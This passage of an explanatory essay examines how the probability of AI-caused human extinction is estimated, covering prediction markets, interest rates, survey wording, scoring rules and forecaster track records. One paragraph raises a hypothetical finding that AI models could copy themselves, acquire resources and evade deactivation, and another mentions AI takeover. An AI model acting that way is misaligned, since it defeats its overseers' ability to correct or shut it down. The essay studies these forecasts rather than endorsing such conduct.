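In an ordinary market, someone who thought that price far too high would bet against it until it fell. Here, betting against extinction means paying 86 for a ticket that pays 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Even someone certain of survival has better uses for the money. Traders who think the price too low have no reason to buy and hold either, since they can't collect if humanity goes extinct. Scrooge McDuck, the pseudonymous creator of several Manifold markets on AI disasters, says that the extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A poll of traders may still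 be informative, but people usually trust market prices because traders lose money when they are wrong, and that reason hardly applies here.

Yudkowsky tried to solve this with a market on extinction by 2030 that closes in 2027 without an answer. Traders can profit before then if the price moves in their favor. But this rewards them for predicting what other traders will think, and nothing ties those opinions to what happens in 2030. At one point his market showed 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on nearly the same event showed 5%. The incentives may explain part of that gap, or his market may have attracted people who share his views.

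Markets on events short of extinction avoid the payout problem. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists such markets, including one on a military operation to slow down AI development. Their prices can show how likely traders think each event is, but someone still has to estimate how likely doom would be if it occurred. Kendiukhov warns that many of these markets have little trading.

### Can interest rates reveal fear of AI?

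Anyone who saves for retirement is betting that they will be around to spend the money and will still need it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, build a forecasting method on this. If people expected AI to kill them, or to make them very rich, they would save less. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form the theory is

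r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the risk of dying, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a jump later on. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The US 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In the first version of their argument, posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or the markets were badly wrong and people worried about AI could borrow cheaply to pay for safety work.

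There is some evidence that people who expect to live longer invest more. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In a study of Huntington's disease, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no evidence on how interest rates respond to a danger that threatens everyone.

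The theory is much more useful for detecting expectations of explosive growth than expectations of doom. A 10% risk of extinction per decade is about 1.05% a year, so if every saver shared Hubinger's worry, the real rate would rise by only about one percentage point, the same amount that separated the two bettors. The 30-year rate moved by more than that during 2022 alone. A very high rate would also be hard to read as a p(doom), because expectations of abundance would raise it just as expectations of extinction would.

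Critics also doubt that informed investors would correct interest rates. An investor who expects the world to end and bets on rising rates profits only if millions of other savers become convinced while there is still time to spend the winnings. A reader of Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the probability of the world ending is 1% or 10%. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than the judgement of the best-informed traders.

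Even the direction of the effect on interest rates is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection, since a stream of new goods could keep people wanting more money however rich they became. People who are unsure whether AI will enrich or impoverish them may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. In a model by Maresca (2025), rates rise even without fear of extinction, because households compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives.

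Andrews and Farboodi studied bond markets around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, one reading is that investors lowered their annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points after each release. It would be strange if faster AI progress had reassured investors in this way. The other reading is that they came to expect slower consumption growth.

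Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI may shift wealth towards rich households, which save more of it, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the changes harder to interpret, because yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but we can't derive a p(doom) from their reactions.

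### Choosing without a payout

Choices can still reveal a belief about extinction if the prize is survival instead of money. Suppose people could spin a wheel that replaces the actual risk from AI with a known one. With probability q AI kills everyone, and otherwise it never does. Someone who would spin at 5%, refuse at 15% and be indifferent at 10% has a p(doom) of 10%. This assumes that, if humanity survives, the future is equally good whether or not they spin. If the wheel also guaranteed a wonderful future, people would accept a higher q. Nobody can offer such a wheel, so people can only guess what they would do.

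Real decisions seldom need such a precise answer. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above a break-even value, as with the umbrella in Oslo. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and is considering measures that would each halve the risk. Each measure's break-even probability is its cost divided by $50 trillion.

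| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Choice at 1% | Choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | pay | pay |
| $5 trillion | 10% | decline | pay |
| $20 trillion | 40% | decline | decline |

Two ministers who put the risk at 1% and 20% would disagree only about whether to fund the $5 trillion measure. If both valued avoiding the catastrophe a hundred times more, every break-even probability would fall by a factor of a hundred, and both would fund all three measures. The decision can therefore depend as much on how bad extinction would be as on how likely it is.

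Sometimes calculating the expected benefit of reducing a risk doesn't require the starting probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the case for a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of more than eight billion.

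The calculation gives the same result whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, because 0.1% here means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the starting point would matter, and the expected saving would be about 820,000 lives at a risk of 10% and 82,000 at 1%. Both are still large numbers for a small institute. The weak point is the assumed reduction, since nobody could measure a change of a tenth of a percentage point, and someone could claim one just as confidently for almost any project. The calculation also treats a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone as equal to saving eight million people for certain, which not everybody accepts.

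### Growth against extinction

AI may also bring large benefits, so a decision about building it should weigh those benefits against the risk of catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones modelled this trade-off in 2024. In one version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones looks for the best number of years, T, for society to use AI before stopping and keeping what it has gained.

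The answer depends on how much people value becoming richer. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units, and each year of AI-driven growth adds another 0.1, so that no level of wealth is ever enough. Society should then maximise

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T),

the probability of survival times the value of a year of life. The best T is 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the risk of extinction along the way is 33%.

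Now suppose the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It still starts at 6, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The best T falls to about four and a half years, with an extinction risk of about 4%. Even in exchange for unlimited wealth, a person with these values would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction (about 14%). Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to build AI. Jones also found that people should tolerate more risk if AI extends their lives, because they are then trading lives against lives rather than against consumption.

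Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner acting for all of humanity should do about an AI takeover. A planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk can't be eliminated. The hope of abundance can outweigh the danger only if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, as in Jones's first case, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

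### Leaders who keep building

*‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports that Amodei has put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%. Many people infer that he can't mean it, because his company keeps building more capable models.

*There’s a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All* (Prediction Market Prof, 2026) takes this view of the warnings that industry insiders gave in September 2026. The essay calls them "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning said without caring whether they are true, and guesses that the companies are preparing to cut their spending. Such a plan can't explain Amodei's range, which dates from 2023. He may still be insincere, since talk of dangerous power may also attract investors, but his conduct alone doesn't establish that.

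He might instead value the benefits very highly. Someone with the first set of values in Jones's model could sincerely put the risk at 25% and still want to go ahead. Someone with the second set would accept a 10% risk for a large enough gain, but never 25%. A company leader also receives a far larger share of the wealth and fame than of the danger, which falls on everyone, so a selfish leader might accept a gamble that would be bad for humanity.

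A leader may also believe that stopping wouldn't help. Suppose he thinks the risk is 20% if his company continues, 21% if it stops while less careful rivals carry on, and 5% if everyone stops. Continuing is then the safer choice for his company, even though a general halt would be far safer. Anthropic has long defended its existence on roughly these grounds. If the leaders of five companies all reason this way, all five will keep building even though each sincerely wants everyone to stop.

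On this explanation, a decision to build depends on the difference between 20% and 21%, and would be the same with 2% and 3%, or 80% and 81%. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the leader's p(doom) from the decision. The belief is also convenient for someone who wants to build anyway. A better test of it is how the leader responds to rules that would bind every company, since rivals would then have to stop too. Someone who gives 20%, says that only competition prevents a halt, and then opposes any enforceable limit on competitors must have some other reason for continuing.

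## How the question shapes the answer

Nearly every figure for the probability of human extinction comes from asking people, because bets reveal so little about it. Someone whose credence in extinction is 5% should answer "5%" when a survey asks for a percentage and "20" when it asks them to complete "1 in X", but most people don't seem to be that consistent.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

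Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the tournament's questions. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. It showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. It asked them to give the chance of each risk as "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million.

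The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. A government that values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion should pay up to $1 trillion to halve a risk of 2%, but only about $1.7 million to halve a risk of 1 in 30 million.

The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of people's individual ratios. But it suggests that people had some idea of how dangerous AI is relative to other threats, and very little idea of what probability to give either.

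The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed testing them separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing lightning listed at 0.0003%. Another would complete "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group's answers should be tiny if the examples drive the effect, and the second group's should be tiny if the format does.

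The lower figures are not necessarily the correct ones. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from natural causes alone by 2100 at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is roughly 650 times the graduates' second figure for extinction from every cause. The "1 in X" format also produces errors. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take a bigger X for a bigger risk, and so judge 1 in 700 more likely than 1 in 500.

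### Scales, round numbers and lists

On a 20-centimetre line running from 0% to 100%, the mark for 1% is 2 millimetres from the 0% end, and the mark for one in a million is 0.0002 millimetres from it, too close to draw. People who type a percentage can give smaller values, but they have to write one in a million as 0.0001%, and most percentages they see in daily life are between 1 and 99. In the "1 in X" format, each tenfold drop in probability takes one more zero. A person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% in one survey and 1 in a million in another, and feel that both express the same opinion.

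People also prefer round numbers. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, asked 395 Americans to type in the percentage chance of human extinction within 50 years. Thirty-four per cent typed 0 and 19% typed 1, while only 5% gave anything in between. The wording, "go extinct" or "be wiped out", made no significant difference. Participants' median confidence in their answers was 80 out of 100, although 49 of them commented that they rarely or never thought about the subject. Someone can be very confident that extinction is unlikely without having any view on whether the chance is 1% or one in a million.

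Other surveys offer a fixed list of answers, so respondents can't record some beliefs. When Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four countries in 2013 about the chance of extinction within a century, the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance". The label for 2 in 10 was "slight possibility", so a respondent who chose by the labels and thought extinction was a slight possibility would have recorded a probability of 20%. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or more.

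Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who runs online psychology studies, gave respondents eighteen answers to choose from in 2017, six of them below 1%. He ran several surveys about extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording and had more than 200 participants each, but the median answer was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other.

That hundred-thousandfold difference may arise because a median can change greatly when only a few answers change. If 101 out of 201 people choose 0.00001% and the other 100 choose 1% or more, the median is 0.00001%. If one person then switches from 0.00001% to 1%, the median becomes 1%. The means in Greenberg's surveys stayed between 11% and 18% because they depended mostly on the minority who gave 50% or more.

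The college graduates' median would similarly have fallen from 5% to 1 in 15 million even if everyone who had answered above 5% kept their answer, as long as nearly everyone else moved to a tiny number. So the experiment shows that many people's low percentages are unreliable, but not that people who say 30% would say one in a million if asked differently.

### What AI Impacts asked

The best-known figures from AI researchers come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Its organisers invited about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, offering them $50 each, and 15% responded. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part.

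In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each participant received one of three randomly chosen questions about extinction, and almost all also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of AI.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
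| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome. Yet its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher and its median was twice as high. A difference in means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had found the same pattern. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Naming a cause may have had that effect here.

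The estimate in the fourth row is surprisingly low. The question covers every extremely bad outcome and is conditional on very capable AI existing, both of which should raise the estimate. But participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and this may have left less for the worst one.

The effects were larger for questions about timing. The survey asked some researchers for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported such effects in every question of this kind in an earlier round of the survey.

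Wording affects AI researchers' answers, but by a factor of about two rather than hundreds of thousands. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods treats the similar medians as evidence that the finding is robust. They do show that the finding holds across the different wordings, but all four questions asked for percentages, so comparing them couldn't reveal a distortion caused by the percentage format.

People still use these figures. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, and in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared AI models with the 2023 respondents. The models were given the first question in the table and told to use as many decimal places as they needed. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating numbers that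 people had first produced by filling in percentages. Their answers are therefore poor evidence that the human figures are right.

### Before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then discussed the talk with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

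Participants chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Using the midpoints of those ranges turns this into a rise from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The audience's initial estimates were far above the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%, although the question was nearly the same. People who attend a talk with that title are presumably more worried than most. The survey also told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and its lowest answer was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 4%. The study can't show how much each of these factors affected the estimates.

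Changing one's answer after hearing new arguments isn't a mistake, whereas changing it because the question's format changed would be. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The changes are more informative when broken down by how much people had already heard about the subject. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

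### Do experts have a number in mind?

These results may mean that people have no settled belief for a survey to measure and make up a number to fit the question. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect among the graduates had surprised the team. But the employee thought it probably affected the tournament's own participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

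Some evidence supports this. Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, so they were clearly willing to go below 1%. Months of argument changed few minds in the XPT, and the best-informed people at Harvard moved least. But people who resist an argument may still give inconsistent answers in different formats, and nobody seems to have asked superforecasters or AI researchers for both a percentage and a "1 in X". A critic commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that the effect could be much weaker in experts and still matter enormously. If it were only a thousandfold, the median forecast of the XPT's AI experts would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

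The answer format can also affect experts in other fields. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who marked several probabilities on a single line and seemed to space their marks partly for looks. Asking them to imagine a hundred patients instead didn't work well, because the cancer was too rare for them to picture that many.

Many AI researchers may also lack a formed view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of participants said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

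Katja Grace, who leads that survey, doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. The 2018 survey supports her, since more than half of its participants wrote 0 or 1 for the 50-year question. She adds that people who have thought about the subject must have come across other rare events, yet don't give lower numbers. Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little, though they note that worried people may think about it more.

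That last result can also support the sceptics. AI Impacts uses the 5% from people who had given the subject little thought to argue that worried volunteers didn't inflate the survey's median. But some of those people couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all, and it is hard to see how their answers could reflect a belief they already held. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%. People may tend to write 5% for something bad and unlikely.

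The survey's results allow a rough test of how much this matters. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the researchers who answered the first question in the table gave at least 10%. If everyone who answered below 10% meant practically zero, the median would fall from 5% to practically zero. But the mean would still be about 11% or more, because the answers below 10% account for at most 5.3 of its 16.2 percentage points. A sceptic would also have to explain why nearly half of these researchers wrote 10% or more. The experiment with the college graduates doesn't show that people write such numbers when they mean one in a million.

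## How forecasts are checked when the event cannot be scored

Even a survey that recorded people's beliefs perfectly would not show whether those beliefs were accurate. For ordinary events, researchers check this by waiting and scoring each forecast against what happened.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is **proper** if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their actual credence.

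The most common proper rule is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The woman in Oslo who gives rain a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it stays dry and 0.81 if it rains. When there are many questions, researchers average the scores, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) do in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*.

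Suppose her credence in rain is q and she reports p. The Brier score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report p affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals her credence q, so she does best by reporting honestly. Without the squaring, if her credence were 10%, she would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p and would do best by reporting 0%.

The **logarithmic score**, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her 10% forecast of rain scores 0.11 if it stays dry and 2.30 if it rains. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, whereas a Brier score can't exceed 1.

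### Scoring 3% against 0.38%

In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two forecasts would score as follows:

| Score in 2100 | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if humanity survives | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| Brier, if AI causes extinction | 0.941 | 0.992 |
| Logarithmic, if humanity survives | 0.030 | 0.004 |
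| Logarithmic, if AI causes extinction | 3.51 | 5.57 |

If humanity survives, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better by less than 0.001. Lowering a rain forecast from 46% to 45% improves the score by ten times as much if the day stays dry.

No other scoring rule would distinguish the two forecasts much better if humanity survives, because both gave survival a high probability. The first gave it 97% and the second 99.62%, so survival would raise the odds in favour of the second by a factor of 99.62/97, or about 1.03. Someone who found the forecasts equally credible in 2022 would, in 2100, give 50.7% credence to the second and 49.3% to the first. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 such periods, all without an extinction.

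Extinction would favour the higher forecast by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to calculate the scores. This also removes the incentive to report honestly. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is q, reports p, and cares only about scores she lives to receive, her expected penalty is (1 − q)p². This is smallest at p = 0, so she should report 0% whatever she believes, just as she should pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only if extinction occurs.

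### Paying people to predict one another

In **reciprocal scoring**, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Since the prizes depend only on the forecasts, the organisers can pay them within weeks, even if the question is about 2100. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and accurate should submit her own best estimate of the truth.

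*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. A random third competed for $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, and another third for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery for the same prizes and knew that accuracy wouldn't matter.

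The median participant's error was below the lottery group's average by 0.53 standard deviations among those scored on outcomes, 0.52 among those scored against the panel, and 0.34 within the lottery group itself. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain participants said they were, those scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes, but better than the lottery group.

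People who tried to predict a good panel's forecasts were about as accurate as people who tried to predict the outcomes themselves. But the superforecasters on that panel were more accurate than any other group on the main measure, so predicting their forecasts was almost the same task as predicting the outcomes. Nobody knows whether any panel's forecasts of human extinction from AI are close to the truth.

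Karger and colleagues discuss the worry that the method rewards agreement instead of accuracy. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

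That last assumption fails for AI risk, where careful work has led some people to estimates of 0.1% and others to 25%. The formal model behind the method also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is right on average. If everyone's evidence is wrong in the same direction, they will agree on a wrong number and still win prizes.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a team of outsiders, however large, can't discover what an AI company's employees have learned from an unreleased model.

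Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams, each of a dozen proven forecasters, estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save, and their answers were similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander liked the approach but said he wouldn't be too impressed if the forecasters had matched the best scientific paper, because they could have found the paper and copied it. Anyone predicting a panel's p(doom) can similarly look up what earlier panels said.

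A reader of Alexander's blog suggested shortening the wait with a chain of prediction markets. Traders today would bet on the price in a market five years from now, traders in that market would bet on the price five years later, and so on until traders in the last market bet on the outcome in 2100. This might work for a question about GDP. For extinction, the price in the last market would be near zero whatever its traders believed, because those who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they were right. Traders in each earlier market would foresee this, so today's price would also be near zero.

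### Scoring the same people on nearer questions

The other substitute is to find out how well people forecast events that come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the XPT's 172 questions to resolve. On the AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result that AI systems reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
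|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because language models improving faster than people expected could account for all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts, and a factor of two to four is a safer estimate. That is still far more than the factor of 1.03 that survival to 2100 would provide.

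But across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own fields.

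The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so the results don't favor either the optimists or the pessimists about extinction. The test was also limited because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

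### Eighteen months of surprises

Most forecasts made after the XPT were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

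Todd includes forecasts he made as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most predictions, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

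These comparisons are less rigorous than proper scoring. A prediction of 32% on FrontierMath is a predicted test score, not a probability, so judging it fairly requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Todd reports that three of his forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and that the two that missed predicted slower progress than occurred. Several of the questions also measure the same underlying trend. Still, the errors are consistently in the same direction. The main exception is the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

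### Does faster progress mean they underestimated the risk?

Forecasters' own answers can help show how much they should change their estimate of risk if they were wrong about the pace of AI progress. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and 5% if progress is rapid. Someone who gave both estimates and then became certain of rapid progress should therefore go from 2% to 5%.

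*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a similar increase for a smaller disaster, based on estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models would gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

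Some people's low estimates did not depend on AI staying weak. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes the 22-person study that Lohn discussed. The worried group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

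The participants also said how their risk estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most useful question they found is expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. If an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, the sceptics' risk estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics gave that finding a probability of about 1%.

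The failed forecasts could matter more if they reveal a flaw in how a forecaster thinks about AI. Lohn noted that the sceptics' figure was low partly because big changes usually happen slowly. AI's results in mathematics weaken that argument, though its small effect on GDP so far supports it. If a forecaster's whole way of thinking about AI is unreliable, so are their estimates for a world of rapid progress. The errors are then a reason to trust both numbers less, but they don't show what the right numbers are. Otherwise, the errors justify raising a low estimate to a few times its original value.

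### AIRO's four models

If human forecasters were too slow about AI, AI models might do better. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk forecasts that AI models produce each week. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which the institute chose for their high scores on a general index of AI capabilities. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median.

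On 10 September the median probabilities of a global catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. If no such catastrophe happens within the 12 months, the 12-month forecast will have a Brier score of 0.00000001, which will show almost nothing about AIRO's accuracy.

The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four was 6%, which is the average of the middle two. Since neither of those can be above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic and can search the same web, so even close agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are right.

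AIRO also measures how the forecast risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming the score is at the 75th percentile of its predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the forecast risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption.

### Have AI models matched superforecasters?

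The case for trusting AIRO rests largely on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the leading system, made by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so its results were quite consistent with equal accuracy. The institute acknowledged wide margins of error and said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

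The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

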